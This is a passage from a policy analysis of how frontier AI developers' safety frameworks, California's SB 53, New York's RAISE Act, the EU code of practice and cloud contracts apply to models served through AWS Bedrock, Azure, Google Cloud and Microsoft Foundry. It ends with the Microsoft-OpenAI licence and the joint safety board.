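It makes sense for hosts to leave capability testing to developers, who can test a model throughout training, including versions without safeguards. A host would gain little by repeating those tests. There is less reason to leave safeguard checks to developers, because a host that runs the model knows more than the developer about what happens on its own platform. A host's framework could accept the developer's finding that a model is dangerous and require the host to check only its own safeguards, but none of the three hosts' frameworks does this.

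### Meta and xAI

According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta judges risk in light of how it plans to release the model, and distinguishes between closed deployment, limited release and open weights. Open weights matter for clouds because anyone can download them, and a host can run the model on its own machines. Bedrock offered Meta's Llama 2 in 2023. Meta cannot take back the copies, so it has to rely almost entirely on its assessment before release. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

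xAI's framework was still a draft when METR surveyed it in March 2025. The company proposed to use benchmarks to measure whether its model, Grok, would help with large-scale violence or weapons of mass destruction. METR listed eight companies whose policies set conditions for halting a deployment, and xAI was not one of them. Without such a condition, the question of whether a halt would extend to partner clouds does not arise.

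### Silence and exclusion

In the table, "silent" means that the text has general wording and no exception for clouds, while "excluded" means that the text covers only the company's own models. The OpenAI row is based on its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Company | Models covered | Condition for release | Who decides | Its own models on other clouds | Other companies' models on its cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
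| OpenAI | Those it "has deployed externally", and some internal ones | Remaining risk at an acceptable level | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | Silent, probably included | Does not arise |
| Google DeepMind | Google's frontier models | Acceptable remaining risk, plus a safety case at critical levels | "The appropriate governance function" | Included by definition | Excluded |
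| Microsoft | First-party frontier models, and others it substantially fine-tunes | Risk rated medium or lower after safeguards | Executive officers or their delegates | Silent, probably included | Excluded unless substantially fine-tuned |
| Amazon | Frontier models "developed by Amazon" | Safeguards that adequately reduce the risk | Senior leadership | Silent, probably included | Excluded |

A commitment that doesn't mention partner clouds should usually be read as covering them. If OpenAI promises to keep a model's risk at an acceptable level and makes no exception for Bedrock, it would be strange for it to argue later that the promise excluded Bedrock. But OpenAI could appear to keep such a general promise by assessing the model with the safeguards on its own platform, without checking whether AWS has the same ones. An outsider reading the assessment might not notice.

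Excluding a model leaves less room for dispute about what a framework covers. A hospital that uses a GPT model through Bedrock gets whatever protection OpenAI's framework provides and none from Amazon's, although Amazon runs the machines and holds the customer's account. The hospital may still benefit from Amazon's filters and abuse detection, but Amazon's safety framework doesn't commit the company to providing them for that model.

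### One dangerous model, a developer and a host

If host B sells developer A's model and the model crosses a danger threshold, it matters a great deal when A finds out.

The frameworks work fairly well if the developer discovers a model's dangerous capabilities before release. The developer must then add safeguards or withhold the model, and a partner cloud can't sell a model it hasn't received. In this case, the frameworks need a provision on partner clouds only if the developer approves the release because of safeguards that the partner cloud lacks.

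In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, under its Preparedness Framework, it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its upcoming model Astra. GPT-6 Astra went on general sale on Amazon Bedrock a month later. Amazon's framework did not require Amazon to make its own judgement about those abilities.

The result would probably have been different if Amazon had built the same model. Amazon's cyber threshold covers models that help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. OpenAI's top cyber tier is more demanding. One way a model can reach it is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model that might reach OpenAI's tier would very likely meet Amazon's threshold, and Amazon's senior leadership would then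 have had to approve the safeguards before launch.

If A finds out after release, when B already has paying customers, the texts differ more:

- **OpenAI as A.** It must investigate and contain the problem under its incident plan. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it must also reassess the risk and update its report on the model if its earlier reasoning no longer holds. OpenAI gives examples of what might prompt this, including riskier integrations into "OpenAI's systems", but does not mention a host's systems.

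- **Google as A.** It may revise its safety case in response to incidents, and a material revision goes back to the governance function for review.

- **Microsoft as A.** It must pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. This is the firmest duty of the four, but pausing a model on another company's cloud would take that company's cooperation.

- **Amazon as A.** It must re-test released models before major updates that could make them more capable, and it has procedures for fixing reported safety incidents quickly. Its promise to hold a model back is mainly about the decision to launch.

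None of the four frameworks explains how a model's developer would get a cloud provider serving the model to act. Amazon and Google also have no duty to act under their own frameworks when another company built the model. Microsoft has none under its framework unless it has fine-tuned the model heavily enough to trigger an exception.

B might well also notice the problem first, in traffic that A never receives. OpenAI's incident plan allows for outside reports and "off-platform activity", so OpenAI could respond to a warning from AWS. But Amazon's framework states only a general intention to share threat patterns "where appropriate", which would not oblige AWS to send that warning. The obligation would have to come from a law or the companies' contract.

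## Laws that hold developers to their published frameworks

Until California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, a frontier developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. Each company still writes its own framework, but the law now requires the company to follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to make years of voluntary commitments enforceable by the state. New York and the European Union have taken much the same approach.

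Under these laws, a developer remains responsible for a model it supplies to a cloud company. But the laws mostly enforce what the developer chose to write in its framework, and they impose almost no duties on the cloud company.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's main duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws.

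The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, how it reviews those safeguards before deployment, and its response to incidents. None of the topics is about third-party hosts. The law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. A company may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If this rule had applied to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic would have had to justify version 3.0, which removed the criterion on third-party environments, though a general justification for the whole rewrite might have been enough.

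SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are also barred from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Catastrophic risk here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

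A large frontier developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company in this category. It is unclear how a court would count violations if a safeguard were missing from one cloud for six months.

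### Does supplying a host count as deployment?

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The only exception is access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, so Anthropic has to supply the model to AWS, a separate company that uses it to sell a service. Supplying the model this way fits the definition of deployment, so Anthropic has deployed Claude before any Bedrock customer sends a prompt. The same goes for OpenAI when it supplies a model to Microsoft or AWS. A copy that AWS received only for testing before launch would probably fall under the exception.

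Anthropic has deployed Claude in Microsoft Foundry even if Microsoft is just a contractor supplying computing power, because Anthropic makes the model available directly to Foundry's customers, who are third parties too. A developer might make this contractor argument about any cloud company, but it is more plausible for Foundry, where Anthropic operates Claude itself, partly on Microsoft's machines.

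It is less clear whether Anthropic also "deploys" Claude to each Bedrock customer, because AWS deals with those customers. Either way, supplying AWS is enough to trigger the developer's duties, including publishing a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) likewise ties the report to making the model available to a third party. A model sold only through a host would therefore need a report.

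The report must list any general restrictions on the model's use, and a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. But a developer that adds a second cloud for an unchanged model would not need a second report, and it does not have to compare safeguards across platforms.

### Which document the state can enforce

Anthropic says in a footnote to version 3.4 of the RSP that it handles SB 53's requirements in "separate compliance frameworks". The RSP remains a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it. In announcing the Frontier Compliance Framework, its framework for California, Anthropic says it covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, as well as protecting model weights and responding to incidents. The announcement does not mention third-party platforms.

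This split limits what California can enforce. For instance, Anthropic promises in the RSP to cover "all publicly deployed models" in its Risk Reports. If it left out a model sold on Bedrock, it would break its own policy, but it would violate SB 53's compliance duty only if its compliance framework contained a similar promise.

OpenAI has made a similar split, and its Frontier Governance Framework is the one covered by SB 53. The framework doesn't define "deployed externally", but SB 53's definition helps clarify the phrase, because a model that OpenAI had supplied only to Microsoft would still count as deployed. OpenAI makes one of its own companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with SB 53 for covered models in the United States.

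Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). SB 53 lets a company use its ordinary framework instead of a separate compliance document if the framework covers the ten topics. If Google did this, its framework's definition of external deployment as release to anyone outside Google would become enforceable.

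### Could a developer breach a silent framework on a cloud?

In principle, yes. The framework has to apply to the developer's frontier models, and SB 53 has no exception for copies on another company's machines. In practice it depends on how specific the promise is. Here are three invented examples:

- **"We run a classifier on every deployed model that could help make biological weapons."** If the classifier is off on Bedrock, the developer has broken this promise, even though it never mentioned Bedrock.
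- **"We apply safeguards appropriate to each model's risk."** The attorney general would have to show that the safeguards on Bedrock were inadequate. The developer could reply that refusal training and AWS's own abuse detection were enough.
- **"A committee reviews our safeguards before launch."** The developer keeps this promise by holding the review, whatever happens on the cloud afterwards.

OpenAI's commitments on misuse are mostly of the second and third kinds. It promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and a documented reason for accepting the remaining risk. Its security commitments are more concrete and include access controls and inspections for the physical infrastructure that hosts unreleased model weights. OpenAI does not limit these measures to its own buildings, but the word "unreleased" may exclude the weights of a model already sold through a third-party cloud.

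Developers' safety commitments are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The criteria were demanding, so a low score does not show that a framework breaks the law. But many commitments were missing or underspecified, and it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague commitment. SB 53 may discourage precision, since a developer that described its safeguards for each cloud would give the attorney general more to enforce.

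The ban on false statements may therefore matter more for clouds than the duty to comply. It covers any statement a developer makes about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy or on a product page. Anthropic says, for example, that its classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic to Covered Models. There is no evidence that this is untrue, but if it were untrue on one cloud, and the gap bore on catastrophic risk, Anthropic could be liable even if its compliance framework never mentioned classifiers. It could defend itself by showing that it had reasonably relied on the host's assurances.

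### What the host has to do

A company that only hosts other companies' models has no duties under SB 53, because the law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model. Fine-tuning a hosted model would not normally change this, since the host would apparently have to use more than 10^26 operations of its own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train models, so they may be frontier developers. Even if they are, each company's framework has to cover only its own frontier models, which most naturally means those it trained.

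SB 53 leaves a gap in incident reporting for models served through third-party clouds. A developer must report a critical safety incident involving one of its models to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These rules cover incidents on Bedrock, but the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. SB 53 does not require AWS to tell the developer or to report the incident itself, though AWS could use the channel open to members of the public.

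The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of Claude's weights from a partner's data centre would be reportable only if it led to death or injury. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, which state senator Scott Wiener called a mistake.

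SB 53's whistleblower protection has a similar limit. It bars Anthropic from punishing a safety employee for telling the attorney general, with reasonable cause, that Anthropic has violated the law. If an AWS engineer reported that a required classifier was missing from Bedrock, the violation would be another company's. SB 53 does not clearly protect that report, though other California whistleblower law might.

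SB 53 also makes an exception where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and "a frontier developer". If an agency buys Claude through AWS, its contract is with Amazon, which did not develop Claude. Amazon might qualify as a frontier developer because of its own models, so it is uncertain whether the exception would apply.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amendments, which bring it close to SB 53, in March 2026. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), its version of those amendments, has the same definition of "deploy" as SB 53, the same duty to comply with a framework and the same ban on false statements. Supplying a model to a host would therefore also count as deployment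 under the RAISE Act. The law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

The law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. The law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which a developer could well use to blame a cloud host.

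The law largely does not cover hosts. Companies that only host or license other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). However, one penalty clause refers to "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a disclosure statement on file. AWS arguably operates Claude, but the law requires the developer to file, so legislators probably did not have hosts in mind.

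For models served through third-party clouds, the most useful addition in New York's law is a broad rulemaking power, which has no equivalent in California's law. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting and publication requirements, and could presumably ask developers to state which safeguards run on which platforms.

### The European code of practice

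The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. In its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to writing and following a framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), they must base decisions about "model development, release, and use" on whether the risks are acceptable, and assign responsibility for those risks within the company.

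The Act applies when a provider supplies a model for distribution or use on the EU market, so supplying a model to a cloud host that sells to European customers would very probably count. The code also calls for safeguards that suit the way a provider distributes its model. OpenAI's promise to consider a model's "release and distribution strategy" closely follows the code's wording, so OpenAI may have written it to meet a regulatory expectation rather than with Bedrock in particular in mind.

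OpenAI publishes only a summary of its European framework. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers, can see the full version and ask about cloud partners. Breaking the EU's code of practice is not in itself illegal, but a developer that breaks the AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What is in force in December 2026

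| Law | Status | Does supplying a host count? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, on the ordinary meaning of "deploy" | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, under the same definition | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act, supported by the code | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Very probably, if the host sells in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

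Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, with rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration later called for federal law to override state rules, including those on AI development. Davis Wright Tremaine considered the California and New York laws prime targets. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and no federal statute appears to have overridden SB 53. Anthropic has argued that Congress should override state law only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime for catastrophic risks.

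SB 53 appears to have led to no public enforcement cases so far. In November, California was still making its first choices about implementation, including how detailed frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Around the start of December, the attorney general and a state senator introduced another bill, which aims to slow AI development and manage its risks (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

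From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. The law requires the office to anonymise and aggregate the information, so readers may not learn whether an incident happened on a developer's own platform or a partner's cloud.

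## What cloud contracts say about developers' usage rules and safeguards

A company that uses Claude through Bedrock agrees to Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic is a party to the contract. A company that uses one of OpenAI's models on Azure agrees to Microsoft's rules and has no contract with OpenAI. The contracts for the other cloud services fall between these two.

These contracts bind customers to a developer's usage rules far more than they bind the developer to its safety promises. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces the contract for Claude. The contract incorporates Anthropic's usage policy, its list of supported countries and several other documents, but does not name the RSP. It also makes those documents the parties' "entire understanding", and Anthropic provides the service "as is". Anthropic could suspend a bank that broke the usage policy,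 but the bank would have trouble suing Anthropic for breaking the RSP if it found that Anthropic's classifiers were missing from Bedrock.

### Claude on Bedrock

AWS runs Claude on Bedrock and bills customers for it, but Anthropic is the seller. Customers accept Anthropic's terms by using the model. They must also submit a first-time usage form, and AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* says no other developer on Bedrock requires one. A large organisation can submit one form for all the accounts under its main account, so the form may reveal little about how each department uses Claude.

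Under the August 2025 version of the terms, Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer, or anyone using the customer's product, is breaking the usage policy. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but it can suspend the customer first. It can also end the contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice.

The terms don't specify how Anthropic would suspend a customer on machines that AWS runs. Bedrock customers log in with AWS credentials, so AWS would presumably have to block the account at Anthropic's request. Two smaller developers on Bedrock are more specific. Stability AI tells customers that notice of a suspension will reach them through their AWS account. If a customer's user breaks the rules, Cohere requires the customer to follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting that user off.

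Suspension is probably Anthropic's most useful remedy. The contract limits damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses. If a third party sues Anthropic over a customer's breach of the usage policy, that limit doesn't apply, and the customer must defend Anthropic and cover the cost. Most disputes between Anthropic and a customer go to private arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin, so the public would rarely hear about them.

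Anthropic also needs to find out about a breach. Under the Service Terms that AWS (2026) published in May, AWS may share information about a customer's use of a model with its developer, but not the customer's content. On 9 June AWS added a clause requiring customers of certain Anthropic models to let it send their content to Anthropic for abuse detection, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. AWS deleted the clause on 1 September, ConductAtlas found, the day Claude Fable 5.1 went on sale. Another clause added in June lets AWS tell Anthropic which Anthropic products customers' requests come from. Its stated purpose is "product-level usage attribution", and it would do little to expose misuse.

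Customers must cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about their identity and how they use Claude, which gives Anthropic one source of information that doesn't depend on AWS. This helps once Anthropic suspects a customer, but it is unlikely to give Anthropic a reason to suspect one in the first place.

AWS can enforce Anthropic's rules too. AWS says it may run automated checks and may suspend a customer who breaks a developer's policies or doesn't answer AWS's questions. Its contract with the customer gives it these powers but doesn't oblige it to use them on Anthropic's behalf.

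Anthropic can update its terms for Bedrock customers, including the usage policy, without AWS's agreement. Updates take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them, or immediately if a change in the law prompted them.

### When the host passes the rules on

AWS itself sells many other models on Bedrock, including Meta's Llama, Mistral's models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Customers who use these models agree in AWS's contract to terms passed down from the developer, usually its licence and sometimes its usage policy.

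A flow-down term can be weaker than a direct contract with the same wording because, as a rule, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. A customer that breaks a flow-down term has broken its agreement with the host, so the host decides what to do. The host may have less reason to act than the developer, since cutting off a customer means losing its fees, and the developer's reputation is the one most at risk. The developer can complain to the host, but what that achieves depends on the agreement between the two companies.

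The parties to a contract can get round this by naming an outsider as a beneficiary with the right to enforce a particular clause. AWS's terms for Lightsail, a simple hosting service, let Microsoft enforce a section on customers' use of Microsoft software. If a host sells a developer's model under flow-down terms, the developer would want a similar clause for its usage policy.

Flow-down terms can also fall behind the developer's current rules. For the gpt-oss models, AWS links to OpenAI's usage policy on a public code-sharing site. The links for the two general models lead to whatever version is current, but those for the two "Safeguard" models in the same family lead to one fixed revision. If OpenAI changed the policy, customers of the Safeguard models could argue that the old rules still applied to them.

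Usage rules often extend beyond the cloud's own customers. Many companies build software on Bedrock and sell it to others, and they have to pass on rules they received from AWS. The software company Hyland's *Third Party* (2026) makes models provided through Bedrock subject to the AWS Service Terms and to AWS's list of terms for each developer. DataRobot's *AI Policy* (2026) holds users to each provider's terms as though they were using the product "directly from such provider".

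The final user learns the rules from these clauses, but Anthropic's own contract on Bedrock is with the software company. Anthropic may suspend that company for a breach by any of its users. But if one of five hundred hospitals using a product built on Claude misused it, suspending the software company could cut off the other 499. Anthropic would probably ask the company to remove the hospital, and so would again rely on someone else to enforce the rule.

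A reseller can also stand between the cloud provider and the customer. AWS now lets its channel partners resell Bedrock, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI, AWS vice president Chen writes in *Amazon Bedrock Now Available for Partner Resale*. Resale of Anthropic's models is "subject to certain limitations", which Chen doesn't specify. Google Cloud's *Términos Específicos del Servicio*, the Spanish version of its service terms, treats an authorised reseller as the customer for most purposes.

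Selling through a reseller doesn't necessarily weaken the developer's position, because the developer can still have its own contract with the customer. When US government agencies buy Claude through Carahsoft, a large reseller, they place the order with Carahsoft, but Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for those sales are an agreement between Anthropic and the agency.

### OpenAI's models on Azure and Bedrock

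Under OpenAI's services agreement, business customers who buy directly from OpenAI may not use its services in ways that violate its policies, and they are responsible for what their own users do. *Terms & policies*, OpenAI's general list of legal documents, includes terms for advertising and the ChatGPT Wallet but no separate terms for customers on other companies' clouds.

On Azure, Microsoft's rules replace OpenAI's for OpenAI's models. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), a software vendor's guide to the rules behind its AI features, directs users of these models to Microsoft's acceptable use policy and its code of conduct for generative AI. For models Optro gets directly from OpenAI, the guide directs users to OpenAI's usage policy.

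Many of the rules probably overlap, so the change may not matter to most customers. But if OpenAI tightened its usage policy, the new rule would not by itself bind Azure customers, because their contract doesn't refer to that policy. The rule would apply to them only if Microsoft changed its own code of conduct, and whether Microsoft must do so depends on its licence from OpenAI.

OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock have a different kind of contract, to which OpenAI is probably a party, as Anthropic is for Claude. AWS Marketplace's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* names OpenAI as the seller, and customers must accept the vendor's end user licence agreement when they subscribe. OpenAI's full usage policy likely applies, but this isn't certain because the listing doesn't set out the licence's usage rules. If it does apply, a company that moved from a GPT model on Azure to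 one on Bedrock would become bound by OpenAI's rules without opening an OpenAI account.

### Claude on Google Cloud and in Foundry

Google's arrangement for Claude looks much like Bedrock's. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers of Vertex AI, Google's AI platform, were an agreement between Anthropic and the customer. Anton231, who asked about Claude 3 Haiku on Google Cloud's community forum, was likewise told that Google had licensed the model from Anthropic and provided it under Anthropic's terms. Both sources concern models now several generations old, and Anthropic may have replaced the terms since.

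Google Cloud's marketplace terms also require customers to make sure that their use of the marketplace complies with Google's own Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. The same clause requires customers to follow the law when they use "the Marketplace and Vendor Products", but the part about the AI policy mentions only the marketplace. If Claude counts as a vendor product, a customer could argue that Google's AI rules don't apply to it and that only Anthropic's do.

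Authorised Google employees may look at prompts flagged on Vertex AI and ask the customer for an explanation, and the customer may lose access for repeated or severe abuse, according to Google Cloud's 2025 description of its abuse monitoring. This review is meant to find breaches of Google's own policies, so even if Google applies it to Claude, a use that only Anthropic forbids could pass.

For Claude in Foundry, Optro directs its users to Anthropic's usage policy and to a Microsoft page on how Foundry handles Claude data. This is one vendor's reading, but it fits the answer that Microsoft's forum moderator gave in April. Exactly whose rules apply under the contract matters less in Foundry than elsewhere, because Anthropic can block a request itself, regardless of whose rule the request broke.

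The contractual position is clearer for Claude Platform on AWS. According to ConductAtlas, AWS made Anthropic's terms binding in its own Service Terms in May 2026, so Anthropic has binding terms as well as the evidence and means to enforce them. AWS keeps the right to change or discontinue the whole service at any time.

### Who may switch the safeguards off

AWS's Responsible AI Policy, which covers third-party models as well as AWS's own (AWS, 2025), bars customers from using its AI services "to intentionally circumvent safety filters and functionality". A Bedrock customer who jailbreaks Claude therefore breaks AWS's rules even if the resulting content is harmless. The same clause bans prompting a model to violate "our Policies", which most naturally means AWS's policies and not Anthropic's.

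The clause restricts only customers, so it doesn't stop AWS or Anthropic from weakening a filter. Neither the clause nor Anthropic's terms for Bedrock guarantee that a filter will be there. A customer can't insist that Anthropic keep its classifiers on or grant an exemption from them.

A Bedrock customer can't undo a model's refusal training by changing a setting, and abuse detection is one of the platform's own protections, according to AWS. But customers can leave some filters off.

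Some contracts give customers a financial reason to leave the optional filters on. AWS promises to defend customers who use its own Nova models against claims that the output infringes intellectual property, unless they interfered with the available filters or failed to enable them. Mistral attaches the same condition to its promise on Bedrock. Anthropic makes a similar promise for Claude with several exceptions, but none of them concerns filters. These clauses mainly cover copyright and patents, and would do little to deter someone who wanted help with a weapon.

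Customers can ask to opt out of Google's abuse logging, and Google decides whether to let them. Microsoft makes the decisions about filters for OpenAI's models on Azure, and OpenAI could influence them only through the two companies' agreement.

### One weapons project on seven routes

Suppose a private manufacturer wants a model to help design targeting software for an armed drone, with a human operator approving every strike. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban weapons development in their general usage policies.

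AWS's own rule is narrower. Its Responsible AI Policy bars using AI "to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control". Here the model would help design the drone but not operate it, and a human would stay in control. The weapons clause therefore doesn't cover the project, though AWS might still object under its general ban on harming people. So whether the project is allowed on AWS depends largely on whether the developer's rule also applies.

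| Route | Whose usage rules apply | Does the developer have a contract with the manufacturer? | Who could notice from the requests | Who could cut the manufacturer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic or OpenAI | The developer's | Yes | The developer | The developer |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic's and AWS's | Yes | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic's, with some Microsoft terms | Probably | Anthropic | Anthropic |
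| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic's and AWS's | Yes | AWS, mainly through automated checks | AWS, or Anthropic with AWS's help |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Anthropic's, and possibly Google's | Yes, under the 2024 terms | Google | Google, or probably Anthropic with Google's help |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock | AWS's, and probably OpenAI's | Probably | AWS, mainly through automated checks | AWS, or probably OpenAI with AWS's help |
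| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft's | No | Microsoft | Microsoft |

On the first three routes, the company that wrote the ban also runs the model. It might still miss the project, because ordinary engineering questions about tracking a moving object don't look much like weapons work. But if it noticed, it could act the same day without asking anyone.

On Bedrock the ban on weapons development is just as binding, but Anthropic is much less likely to learn of a breach. AWS's staff can't normally read customers' requests to most Claude models, so detection depends on automated systems, which would have to flag a use that Anthropic forbids but AWS's weapons clause allows. If the model helped with the code without being jailbroken, the manufacturer wouldn't break the rule against circumventing filters.

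Now suppose a newspaper reports on the project, so the developer no longer has to detect it. Anthropic could write to the manufacturer, demand an explanation under the contract and suspend its use of Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic would probably need AWS to carry out the suspension, but it would have a clear legal basis to request it. If the manufacturer were using a GPT model on Azure, OpenAI would have no contract with the manufacturer to invoke. It could ask Microsoft to act, but Microsoft would apply its own code of conduct. If that code allowed the project, the manufacturer could continue, even though OpenAI would have banned the project on its own platform.

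The result changes again if the manufacturer uses Claude inside another company's software. The software company has the Bedrock account, so Anthropic's contract is with that company. A well-drafted flow-down clause, which passes Anthropic's usage rules on to the software company's customers, would still forbid the drone project, but the software company would have to enforce it. Anthropic's main threat would be to suspend the software company, whose only fault was failing to notice the project.

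### The agreements behind the public terms

The public terms are defaults, and large customers often negotiate their own. The AWS Service Terms allow a separate agreement between AWS and the customer, and Anthropic's Bedrock terms can be amended by a document that both sides sign. A bank or drug company might therefore have an exception to a usage rule, or a promise of longer notice before a suspension, that no outsider knows about. Similarly, a published standard agreement for government customers doesn't show what a particular agency negotiated.

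Public terms also change often. By October 2026, ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* had captured 26 versions of the document. The clause under which some customers' content went to Anthropic lasted twelve weeks, so someone who read the terms only in May and September would have missed it.

The agreements between developers and hosts matter more, but they are mostly secret. Only those agreements could show whether AWS must run Anthropic's classifiers on Bedrock, how quickly it must act on a request to suspend someone, and whether Anthropic may inspect the results. The customer-facing terms are consistent with a host having strict duties to the developer or almost none. The main exception to this secrecy is Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models, parts of which the two companies have made public.

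## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and the joint safety board

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032, and a safety promise that OpenAI makes alone doesn't bind Microsoft. The two companies tried to address this by setting up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before release. Microsoft later admitted that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the board approved it. It is unclear whether the board still exists.

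### From exclusive rights to one host among several

The partnership began in 2019. Microsoft gained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020 and invested $10 billion in 2023, according to GeekWire's report on chief executive Satya Nadella's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) said in January that its rights covered OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as its Copilot assistant. The contract was due to run through 2030, and OpenAI's API was exclusive to Azure.

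After Bing's chatbot launched, the Wall Street Journal reported that a few Microsoft teams could see OpenAI's code and model weights but most could not, according to an agency summary in Lokmat Times.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and amended it in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long Microsoft's rights last | Through 2030 | Through 2032 for models and products | Through 2032 |
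| Exclusive? | Yes, for the API | Yes, until artificial general intelligence (AGI) | No |
| What OpenAI may sell on other clouds | Not the API | Products other than the API, plus API access for US national security customers | All its products |

Under the October agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI, roughly a system that can do anything a human can.

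Amazon was the main reason for the April change. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion deal with AWS, according to index.vn. AWS would also be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses.

Microsoft thought its own contract limited that deal. According to *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal*, Microsoft maintained that Frontier would stay on Azure, as would any "stateless" API calls (those that carry no memory between calls) sold through Amazon. On that view, Amazon would have sold access to models that Microsoft ran. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft had considered going to court.

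The amendment ended the dispute, and AWS now runs OpenAI's models itself on Bedrock. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reported that Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and keeps its stake of about 27%.

OpenAI probably has more control over safety on Bedrock than on Azure. It is the named seller of at least one of its models on Bedrock, and it could make safeguards a condition of supplying Amazon with the next one. This is an inference, because Amazon's contract with OpenAI is private. On Azure, OpenAI would have to ask Microsoft for new conditions when Microsoft already has rights to its models for another six years.

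### What "appropriate safety guardrails" might mean

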